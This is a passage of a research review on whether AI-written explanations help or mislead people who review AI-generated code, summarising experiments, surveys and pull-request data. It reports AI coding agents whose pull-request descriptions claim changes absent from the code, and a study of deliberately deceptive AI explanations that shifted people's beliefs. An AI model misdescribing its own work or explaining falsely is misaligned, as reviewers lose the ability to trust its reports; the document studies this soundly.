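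The survey shows a similar difference. Participants rated correct assertions as more complete than incorrect ones, and their ratings of correct assertions rose slightly with the number of mutations each could catch (a correlation of 0.18). They had some sense of how much an assertion covered, even when they missed an error in its logic.

A negative example would expose the list assertion at once, but participants mostly used negative examples after becoming suspicious, and few tried to break an assertion that already seemed right. Participants judged an assertion wrong in 29 responses. They used negative examples in 18 of these, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion raised by another strategy.

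This may also explain why people in the survey who caught an incorrect assertion took longer, at 123 seconds on average, than people who accepted one, at 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. Slower reading may have helped people find faults, or people who had already noticed something odd may have spent the extra time confirming it.

Intuition was the least reliable strategy. Participants in the think-aloud study used it in 12 responses and got 7 of them wrong, out of 11 wrong answers in the whole study. One participant, after concluding that an assertion sounded correct, said, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

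These results may not fully apply to code review, because Kaufman and colleagues told participants to assume that the function was correct and to judge the assertion, whereas a reviewer judges the code itself. The functions were short and self-contained, taken from HumanEval, a set of problems that OpenAI published for testing code-writing models. The comments came from older OpenAI models, and each described a single assertion. The researchers suspect that more complex code would make matters worse, but they did not test this.

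Participants answered in an online questionnaire, so the results concern people who mostly judged the code by reading it. Kaufman and colleagues do not say whether participants could run the code elsewhere. Running the list assertion would have helped only someone who thought to repeat a value in the first list.

### Explanations that record what the code did

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can help. It describes AutoSD, a repair tool in which a language model proposes a hypothesis about a fault and an experiment to test it. AutoSD runs the experiment in a debugger, which can pause a program and show its values, and the model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. After at most three rounds, the model writes a fix. The hypotheses, experiments and results serve as the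 explanation of the fix.

In one case, the fix converted text to lower case, which looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the changed line. The explanation included the hypothesis that capital letters were causing the fault, and evidence that the running program contained the word "Chunked" with a capital C. So a reviewer could see the value that caused the failure as well as the model's account of it.

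The researchers asked 14 students and six professional developers to review fixes from a set of 12, half for faults in real projects and half for mutations planted in small functions. Every fix passed the test that had originally failed, but four were wrong. Each participant saw six fixes, along with the faulty code and the test, and got an explanation for three of them, chosen at random. This let the researchers compare reviews done with and without an explanation.

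Participants were more accurate with an explanation on seven of the 12 fixes and less accurate on two. They did better on five of the six fixes from real projects, including both of the wrong ones, so the explanations did not simply make them approve more fixes. They took about as long with explanations as without.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. About five people judged each fix with an explanation and five without, so one person's answer could change the accuracy for a fix by 20 percentage points. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven gains and two losses would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

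The two losses had different causes. On one fix, people who read the explanation became more cautious and said they needed more information. On the other, those who answered wrongly had accepted the tool's reasoning without examining it much, so an explanation can mislead even when it contains real values.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones helped. For one of the wrong fixes from a real project, only 16 percent liked the explanation, yet participants judged the fix more accurately with it than without it. Reviewers might dislike an explanation because its reasoning looks weak, and that weakness could alert them to a problem in the code, but the researchers did not test this.

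More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD's explanations, but only one of the six professionals was. The professionals wanted explanations that connected the fix to a specification or to the purpose of the software. Without that connection, they said, they had to check the explanation rigorously and gained little from it. Someone still has to know what value a program should have held, because a debugger can show only the value it did hold.

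The recorded values are a likely reason for AutoSD's better results, and some students said they used them. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include explanations without the values. The tasks also differed from those in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. AutoSD's participants judged repairs and could see a test that had exposed the original fault.

### When the AI's recommendation is always right

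Reviewers may also get advice from an AI on whether to approve a change. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested how explaining this advice affects people. The 34 participants, about half of them working developers, were asked to accept or reject nine pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-4o had recommended a decision on each one.

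Each participant reviewed three sets of three pull requests, with a different amount of explanation for each set. For one set, they saw only the recommendation. For another, they also saw a list of comments giving the reasons for it. For the remaining set, they saw the recommendation, the comments and highlights in the code, which they could hover over to read how each piece of code had led to a comment. After each set, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

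| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Decisions that followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, comments and notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, but agreement was highest with comments alone. Only two differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the fullest explanations more than the bare recommendation, and they agreed more often with the commented recommendation than with the bare one. The drop in agreement from 89 to 77 percent narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.063).

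Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give reviewers more to disagree with. Participants had to justify each decision in writing, and everyone who questioned the AI's reasoning had seen the fullest explanation. One of them noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change. The participant had read carefully, but the project had rejected that change, so the decision was wrong by the experiment's standard.

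The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done, so a participant who followed it without reading anything would have scored 100 percent. The rise from 67 to 89 percent could mean that comments helped people see why a change deserved acceptance or rejection. It could equally mean that comments would make people follow any recommendation, including a wrong one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish these possibilities, and they propose an experiment that varies both the explanation and whether the recommendation is correct.

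The result has two other weaknesses. A project may reject working code because of, say, its style or duplication, so its decision is an imperfect measure of correctness. More than half of the reasons participants gave were about how easy the code would be to maintain. A programming mistake also paired some pull requests with certain kinds of explanation more often than with others, so differences between the pull requests may account for part of the effect.

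An earlier experiment leaves the same question open. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers attempted a short JavaScript problem alone, then received a ChatGPT solution with or without comments. The researchers measured how closely each person's final code resembled the solution, ignoring comments. People took more from commented solutions (p = 0.027), and expertise made no significant difference to the effect.

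Li and colleagues recommend that AI coding tools include comments to encourage adoption. That would be good advice if comments made people adopt correct code more readily than faulty code, but that experiment could not show this because all of its solutions were correct. It is plausible that comments affected adoption more than judgment, since a programmer may use a commented solution because it is easier to adapt, without judging its correctness any better.

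Explanations can also make a false alarm look convincing. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) concerns tools that scan code for security faults without running it and often flag safe code. In a preliminary study, some AI-written explanations presented these false alarms as real vulnerabilities. A reviewer who believed one of these explanations would reject sound code. The researchers attribute these errors to the model's reliance on an isolated piece of code. Developers at a later workshop asked for shorter explanations with clearer links to the code.

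Research on database queries, which are short programs for retrieving data, has similar gaps. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), most participants said explanations helped them find the wrong part of an AI-written query, but half did not find them useful for fixing it. These are opinions, and the AutoSD experiment gives reason to treat them carefully. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) leaves open whether people notice when a query runs normally but returns the wrong data, and proposes planting such errors to find out.

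### Faithful explanations for people who cannot read the code

Some people can judge AI-written code only by its explanation. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied marketing and sales professionals, who increasingly ask AI systems to analyze data for them. The system writes and runs a program, then describes its method and results. The user may never see the program and could not judge it if they did.

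Virk and Liu gave 10 such professionals eight analyses of sales data for a fictional television company. The participants saw only the explanations, not the code. The researchers had checked each explanation and corrected any that misdescribed the program. Every analysis had at least one flaw in its approach. The participants had good reason to look for flaws, because each task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of $8 in basic pay. They also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticizing it.

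Participants still missed serious flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to spot. One task was to find how much sales would increase with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Another was to find how to maximize sales by adjusting factors such as advertising. No participant noticed that the AI kept every factor within its past range, so it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had before. Most also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays, which marketing professionals know about.

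Participants were better at spotting a bad step than a missing one. This is partly because an accurate explanation describes what a program does and may not show what its author forgot. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, participants could compare an assertion with a clear written description, but the business users had a broad goal and had to work out for themselves what a sound analysis would include.

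Virk and Liu then tried to improve the explanations by dividing each one into marked steps, and tested them with 18 more professionals. In half of the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step, much as HILDE did for programmers choosing among pieces of code. In the pricing task, eight of nine people noticed the flaw with marked steps alone, compared with four of nine when the alternatives were included.

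The alternatives had uneven effects across the other tasks. People shown them found the most flaws in four of the eight tasks, though those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. In three others, they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Some participants found the alternatives too technical, and several wanted charts and concrete results instead of a description of statistical methods. These comparisons are only suggestive, because only nine people saw each version of each task and the second survey used new AI-written analyses.

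Every analysis in the study also had flaws, so the study cannot show whether clearer explanations made people better at judging or just more critical. Some of the criticism was mistaken. One participant objected that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training, which reverses normal practice. Every participant also had an explanation, so the study measures how well people can judge from a good explanation, not how much the explanation added.

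### Early evidence from ChatGPT's answers

Concern about persuasive explanations of code goes back at least to ChatGPT's first year. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52 percent of them. The answers came from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, but the experiment on how people judged them remains relevant.

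Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with answers written by people. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly. Each participant got through about five questions in the 20 minutes allowed. Participants could search the web and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Everyone ran at least some of the code.

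Participants failed to recognize wrong ChatGPT answers 39 percent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in about 35 percent of comparisons, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (about 63 percent) wrongly, so there is no sign that participants chose its answers mainly when it was right.

The 39 percent failure rate in Kabir and colleagues' study is lower than the 51 percent that Kaufman and colleagues found, but the two are hard to compare. Kabir's participants could run code and had a second answer for comparison, and the errors were sometimes in the text rather than the code. They more often missed errors that were hard to check, such as those that required running a program in a full development environment or reading long documentation.

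When asked why they had believed wrong answers, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. The participants' accounts suggest that explanations contributed to the mistakes, though people do not always know what influenced them. Nobody in the experiment judged the same code without an explanation, so we cannot tell how many people would have made the mistakes anyway.

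## Why do explanations of wrong code persuade?

Explanations of wrong code probably persuade reviewers for four reasons. A reviewer may check that the explanation matches the requirement but not that the code does. The explanation may be true but leave out the faulty part of the code. If the model misread the request, its code and explanation may agree because both follow from the same misreading. And checking code takes effort, so a reviewer may go by how clear and confident the explanation sounds.

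The experiments on code described so far were not designed to separate these reasons. Some of the clearest evidence comes from studies outside programming, in which people judged exam answers or news headlines that they had little means of checking. Reviewers can run code, so these results may overstate how much an explanation would sway those who do.

### Checking the explanation instead of the code

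Code is slow to read, but the explanation and the requirement are both in ordinary language, so a reviewer can compare them quickly. When the two match, as they do for the /safedir function, the reviewer may feel they have checked the code.

Programmers often read the text first, as most participants did in Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, but they may then read the code properly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, some engineers used the prompt given to the model to guide their review, so they also had the requirement to compare the code against.

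Kaufman and Murali found that exact comments brought no significant improvement. This result counts against the simplest version of this account, because programmers who mainly compared the comment with the requirement should have caught many of the wrong assertions. Perhaps participants compared the two texts too loosely to notice a small difference.

Reviewers also seem to react when a description plainly doesn't fit the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* scored 23,247 pull requests on how well their descriptions matched the code changes. Projects accepted 28 percent of those with badly mismatched descriptions and 80 percent of the rest. Reviewers who compared descriptions only with requirements would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

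Much of that gap comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only 3 percent of those 234, perhaps because many were unfinished. The researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The published figures imply that projects accepted about 62 percent of the mismatched pull requests from the other four agents and about 82 percent of their other pull requests.

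The score is also crude. It compares the description's length with the size of the change, the kinds of file the description mentions with the kinds that changed, and the description's wording with the type of task. It does not check whether the code behaves as described. Reviewers may notice when a description mentions tests that don't exist but still believe one that overstates what the code does.

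Researchers could directly test whether reviewers rely on the match between explanation and requirement by showing them the same wrong program with either an explanation that restates the requirement or one that describes what the code does. If reviewers approved the program equally often in both cases, they would not be relying on that match.

### Leaving out the faulty part

A reviewer can catch a false explanation by comparing it with the code, but this doesn't work when the explanation is true and leaves out the fault. Suppose a function is meant to average any list of numbers, including an empty one, but crashes on the empty list. Its comment reads "Adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are." That accurately describes the code, so comparing the two won't reveal the fault. The reviewer has to think of the empty list unprompted.

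This would explain why Kaufman and Murali's under-specified comments made programmers more confident, and why the marketing and sales professionals who judged data analyses were better at spotting a bad step than a missing one. The pull request data also suggest that omissions may bother reviewers less than false claims do. Copilot's mismatched descriptions mostly claimed changes that were not in the code, and projects rejected nearly all of its pull requests with the worst mismatches. With another agent, Cursor, the most common problem was that descriptions left out significant changes. Projects accepted 21 of Cursor's 31 badly mismatched pull requests (68 percent), close to the 73 percent they accepted of its others. But 31 pull requests is a very small sample, and code can be good even when its description leaves things out.

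If explanations mislead people by leaving out objections, supplying those objections should help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested something close to this. High school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

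| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favor. They also accepted fewer right answers, so part of the difference came from being more cautious about all answers.

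Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong, while traces and one-sided arguments merely persuade them. Their figures don't clearly support this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Sensitivity (*d′*) works out at about 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.44 with a one-sided argument, 0.54 with a two-sided one and 0.57 with the trace, so all the explanations seem to have helped a little. Participants judged only about 100 wrong answers in each condition, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

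Two-sided explanations might work better for code than for exam problems, because an argument against a program can name an input that breaks it, and the reviewer can try that input. These participants could only weigh one argument against another.

### When code and explanation share a misreading

When one model writes both the code and the explanation, a single misreading of the request can shape both. The explanation then matches the code, which can convince a reviewer even though the match is little evidence that the code is right.

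Misread requests were common in early AI-written code. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) sorted 333 faulty Python programs written by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex into ten categories. The tasks came from real open-source projects, and each request was a function's opening line and a short description. The largest category was misinterpretation, in which the code does something other than what was requested. It accounted for 21 percent of the labels (a program could have more than one). Missing corner cases, in which the code works except on some unusual inputs, accounted for 15 percent overall and 24 percent for Codex, the strongest of the three models.

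In one task, the request was to "Convert a number to a string, using the given alphabet." PanGu-Coder wrote, in essence:

```python
def int_to_string(number, alphabet):
    return alphabet[number]
```

This code returns the single character at the given position in the alphabet. If the alphabet is the digits 0 to 9, it correctly turns 7 into "7". For 12 it should return "12", but the alphabet has no character at position 12, so the program stops with an error.

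Tambon and colleagues studied only the code, so the two explanations here are hypothetical. "Converts the number to a string using the alphabet" fits the request and seems to fit the code. "Returns the character at position `number`" would expose the misreading to anyone who knew what the requester wanted. A shared misreading is therefore most dangerous when the explanation is as vague as the request.

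Getting the explanation from a different model may not solve the problem. In another task, the function was supposed to turn bytes (a computer's raw data) into text, but a stray line break made the request ambiguous. All three models misread it, and their faulty programs tried to produce bytes instead. In a third task, the request did not accurately describe what the original function did, and every faulty program in the sample came from misinterpreting it. Each model had also written at least one correct program for that task, so comparing several attempts might reveal an ambiguity that a single explanation would not show.

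The researchers also surveyed 34 people who work with language models. Respondents rated missing corner cases the hardest faults to diagnose and misinterpretations the hardest to fix. The three models are long out of date, and the proportions will be different for current ones, but an ambiguous request can still mislead a much better model or a person.

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and Pu (2026) introduced faults into 50 programs written by people and checked whether a model's summaries of the 150 resulting samples reflected the changes. Only 49.3 percent of the summaries were accurate, and the model often described what the code was meant to do instead of what it did. A model explaining its own code usually also has the request in its context, which may make it even more likely to describe the intended behavior.

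Repair experiments indirectly support the idea that a summary of faulty code tends to repeat the misunderstanding behind the fault. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025), a model summarized faulty code before trying to fix it. The summaries helped most with bugs that were new to the model, and less when the original failure came from a deeper misunderstanding of the task.

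### How much a matching explanation shows

How much a reviewer learns from an explanation that matches the requirement depends on how often wrong code comes with one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of changes are wrong, and that the explanation matches the requirement for 98 percent of correct changes and 90 percent of wrong ones.

Out of 1,000 changes, 800 are right, and 784 of those have a matching explanation. The other 200 are wrong, and 180 of those have a matching explanation. In total, 964 changes have a matching explanation, and 180 of them are wrong. The chance that a change is wrong is therefore 20 percent before a reviewer reads a matching explanation and 18.7 percent afterwards.

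Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of error after reading = odds before × (matching rate for wrong changes ÷ matching rate for right changes)

= (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.90 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.23

Odds of 0.23 to 1 are a probability of 18.7 percent. The explanation affects these odds only through the second bracket, which is about 0.92. If that bracket were exactly 1, reading a matching explanation would not change the odds.

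The chance of error depends most on the assumption that explanations match for 90 percent of wrong changes. If explanations matched for every right change instead of 98 percent of them, the chance of error would fall only to 18.4 percent.

| Wrong changes with a matching explanation | Chance of error after reading one |
|---|---|
| 98% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 2.5% |

Khatib and colleagues' result suggests a rate of up to about half for planted mutations, which would make explanations moderately informative. The rate could well be higher for a model's own misreadings, and higher still if developers train models to write explanations that people like.

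Longer explanations do not help much if they only repeat the match. Even five independent matching explanations would lower the chance of error only to 14 percent. A comment, a pull request description and a chat reply from the same model are not independent, so together they would lower it by less.

A mismatch is more revealing. Under the original assumptions, 20 wrong changes and 16 right ones have explanations that don't match the requirement, so 56 percent of these changes are wrong. They are worth checking closely, but a reviewer who relied on mismatches alone would catch only 20 of the 200 wrong changes.

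The calculation covers only whether the explanation matches the requirement. An explanation can also include an input and the result the code should give, which the reviewer can check by running the code. Suppose 98 percent of correct changes but only 30 percent of wrong ones pass this check. If the code passes, the chance that it is wrong falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

That gain comes from running the code, and the explanation helps by supplying an input to run. A reviewer could check an explanation of `int_to_string` that named only the number 7, but the check wouldn't reveal the bug because the faulty program handles 7 correctly. The reviewer also needs to know from the requirement that the predicted result is correct.

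### When checking is costly

To judge a program properly, a reviewer may have to trace its logic, read documentation or set up an environment to run it, but judging whether an explanation sounds competent takes seconds. If reviewers rely on that impression to save effort, explanations should persuade most where checking is hardest, and wrong explanations should be much less persuasive where people can easily check them.

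*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found this pattern in an experiment with 205 people. Participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a few sentences of explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written the explanations for both kinds in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, and in about 65 percent of cases they said they had based the rating on the explanation.

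| Ratings | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, while people who relied on their own knowledge did not. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more.

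Code resembles mathematics and logic in that a reader can follow the steps instead of having to know the facts, and participants were better at distrusting wrong answers in those subjects. A long change to an unfamiliar program is more like a hard question, though. The experiment measured trust, but a reviewer who trusts an explanation may still test the code before approving it. The researchers also removed the explanations that an AI judge rated least trustworthy, so the ones participants saw were unusually persuasive.

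Fan and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade best when they imitate an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Their ranking of 126 style combinations supports the claim about citations and statistics better than the claim about tone. Four of the ten most persuasive combinations used citations or statistics, and none of the ten least persuasive did. Six combinations in each group used a neutral tone.

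Every condition in that experiment included an explanation, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts with and without explanations in a study of 589 people. Participants rated how true news headlines were from 1 to 5, received an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. Some got only the verdict, such as "This is true", and others also got a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

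A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. This is good evidence that explaining a false claim can make it more persuasive than stating it alone. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, possibly because people who already lean towards the truth have less far to shift their ratings when an honest explanation confirms it.

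Participants responded to more than fluency. Deceptive explanations of false headlines persuaded them less when the reason given, even if true, would not have proved the verdict. Some readers apparently noticed the gap in the logic. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

The effect could be much smaller in code review than with headlines, because a programmer who doubts an explanation can run the code and may find the fault in a minute. The results on headlines are most relevant when running the code is slow, as it was for some of the errors that people missed in the early ChatGPT experiment, or when the reviewer sees no reason to doubt the code.

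In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants tended to accept answers when they felt they had understood. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, but their judgments were right only 56 percent of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and were right 67 percent of the time. However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

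Wrong explanations can do harm even when the AI's answer is right. In an experiment reported in *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people identified the architectural styles of buildings in photographs. Three of the four groups had help from an AI whose answers were always correct. The group that saw only the answers got 88 percent right, the group that also saw correct explanations got 92.5 percent, and the group that saw the answers with explanations describing a different style got 86 percent.

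The wrong explanations led some people to reject correct answers, which suggests that people were reading the content. Participants could open a description of the three styles at any time, so checking was easy. In a later test without the AI, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 63 percent, while those who had seen correct ones scored 72.5 percent. The researchers interpret this as lasting harm, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (corrected p = 0.085).

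Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment cannot show whether explanations make people accept wrong code. But it suggests a different risk, that a reviewer who believes a false account of working code may reject the code, or may approve it and carry the misunderstanding into the next review.

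## Are reviewers more careful when they know an AI wrote the change?

Most reviewers say they are more careful when they know an AI wrote the change. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, nearly two thirds said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and many said they wanted more evidence before approving. Experiments show less of this caution. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a proposed change labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on participants' decisions, but they accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex.

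### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues recruited respondents from 31 countries by emailing open-source developers and posting on LinkedIn. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests written mostly by an AI system.

For human-written code, 52.7 percent reported high or very high initial trust that it was correct, compared with 15.5 percent for AI-written code. Judging by each person's two answers, 64.9 percent trusted the AI-written code less, 24.3 percent trusted both equally and 10.9 percent trusted the AI-written code more. Experienced developers and reviewers were about as likely as others to trust AI-written code less.

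| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what most often convinces them to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behavior are what most often convince them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation is what most often convinces them | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| They would block a change if a doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They would approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
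| They run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Unclear ownership makes them stop a review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The questions about doubt described a part of the change that was probably fine but that the reviewer could not verify in time. All the differences in the table except the fall in reliance on explanations were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

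More respondents used tests to investigate AI-written code, but fewer considered passing tests enough reason to approve it. These answers are compatible because a test can reveal one fault without ruling out others. Some respondents also complained that AI-written tests were superficial.

Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. For human-written changes, understanding the author's intent from the description came first on average and running the code came seventh. For AI-written changes, reasoning about difficult logic came first and checking tests second, while understanding intent fell to fourth and running the code rose to fifth. These rankings can't be used to tell whether anyone spent more time in total. Respondents used about the same number of checking methods for both, averaging 3.03 for human-written code and 2.90 for AI-written code.

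Respondents relied most on their own reasoning, which is not especially safe. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who mostly judged assertions by reading them accepted about half of the wrong ones. The survey answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Although more people said their own reasoning convinced them to approve AI-written code, fewer said they mentally simulated its difficult logic (46.2 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for human-written code).

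Ownership matters to reviewers because they often judge a change partly by its author. For human-written code, 77.9 percent said the author's track record influenced their trust. For AI-written code, 57.5 percent considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3 percent considered the tool's reputation. For AI-written code, 33.9 percent said a statement that someone could explain and maintain the change would make review more efficient, compared with 16.3 percent for human-written code. Interest in having a named maintainer hardly differed between the two. Reviewers seem to want assurance that someone understands the code, which a name alone doesn't provide.

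The survey may exaggerate the difference in caution. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first, so respondents knew they were making a comparison and may have guessed what the researchers expected. They may also have pictured different kinds of changes, such as a colleague's small fix and an agent's large rewrite.

More caution would not necessarily mean better judgment, since a reviewer who blocks more changes also holds up more correct ones. Rahman and colleagues warn that demanding extra checks on every AI-written change, whatever evidence comes with it, could waste reviewers' effort. In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, they report that AI authorship alone did not lead respondents to reject a change. Respondents' willingness to review a change depended on factors such as its size, the evidence behind it and whether someone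 would answer questions.

### Experiments with labels

An experimenter can test whether knowing the author changes a reviewer's decision by showing people the same code with different provenance labels, which identify the author as a person or an AI system. Participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is a rewrite of code in response to a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, a person can accept a revision with a single click.

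The researchers varied the label, the complexity of the code and whether the revision was correct. They suspected that complex code would make people rely on mental shortcuts and accept the revision. People did accept wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the researchers found no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

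The experiment is decent evidence against a large effect of labels on this kind of decision, but not against a modest one. Suppose half of the 385 participants saw a wrong revision, split evenly between the two labels, and about half of them accepted it. With about 96 people per label, the experiment would have roughly an even chance of missing a true difference of 14 percentage points. It would probably have detected a difference as large as the one in the survey, where the share of people who would block a doubtful change rose by 24.5 points.

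An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, did find a small effect. Its 37 student participants accepted pull requests less often when they were attributed to a machine than when they were attributed to a man or a woman. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool from before the era of language models, so people may have had different expectations of it.

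The best evidence that labels can help comes from a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024), in which researchers tracked the eye movements and code-editor actions of 28 participants as they checked and repaired AI-written code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably recognize AI-written code unaided, and that those who knew an AI had written it searched and checked more. According to Rahman and colleagues, the participants who knew also performed better on some measures.

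Tang's participants had to repair the code, so they were already looking for problems. A label might make people search harder when they are already looking, but not stop someone who is about to click "accept". That would explain why the experiment on revisions had different results, but the two studies also used different participants, code and measures, and Tang's sample was small, at 28 people.

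If people can't recognize AI-written code by reading it, they will know its origin only if told. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labeling AI-written code where it is reviewed, and comparing similar reviews with and without the label under a team's real working conditions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use, and about three quarters required human involvement. Disclosure may help a project trace the source of a fault later or work out whom to ask about the code, even if it prevents few wrong approvals.

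### Why stated and observed caution may differ

One possible reason is that survey respondents answered the two questions side by side, so they would notice that one concerned an AI. Each participant in the experiment on revisions saw only one label and had nothing to compare it with.

The survey respondents may also have been reacting to problems in the changes, not just to who wrote them. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5 percent said the AI missed the project's context or constraints, and 26.6 percent mentioned the size or number of changes. Agents' pull requests may have these problems more often than people's do. An experiment that puts an "AI" label on identical code removes these differences, so reviewers could be more careful with AI-written changes at work and still ignore the label in an experiment.

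Distrust also doesn't always change what people do. The engineers Bappy and colleagues observed had limited trust in AI output but relied on it anyway.

Even a reviewer who acts on distrust may not find the fault. A reviewer who knew that an AI wrote the /safedir function might read it twice and test it with additional ordinary paths, but wouldn't know from that to try "..". Complex code makes this problem worse because it gives a reviewer more places to look.

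An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly labeling realistic pull requests as AI-written, some right and some wrong, and recording what reviewers checked as well as what they approved. If the label increased checking but not the number of wrong changes caught, reviewers would be having trouble finding the faults. If checking did not increase either, the label would not have made them more careful. Rahman and colleagues suggest a further comparison between labels alone and labels with project-specific evidence.

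### How projects review agents' pull requests

Public GitHub records show what people do at work, and often show whether an agent was involved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of agents' pull requests in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the ag
 pull requests that projects merged (added to their code) had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. By this measure, projects were much less careful with agents' work at first, but became about as careful with it as with people's.

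Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, who found that over time, individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less. Both trends could be real if more pull requests now get a review but each review is less thorough.

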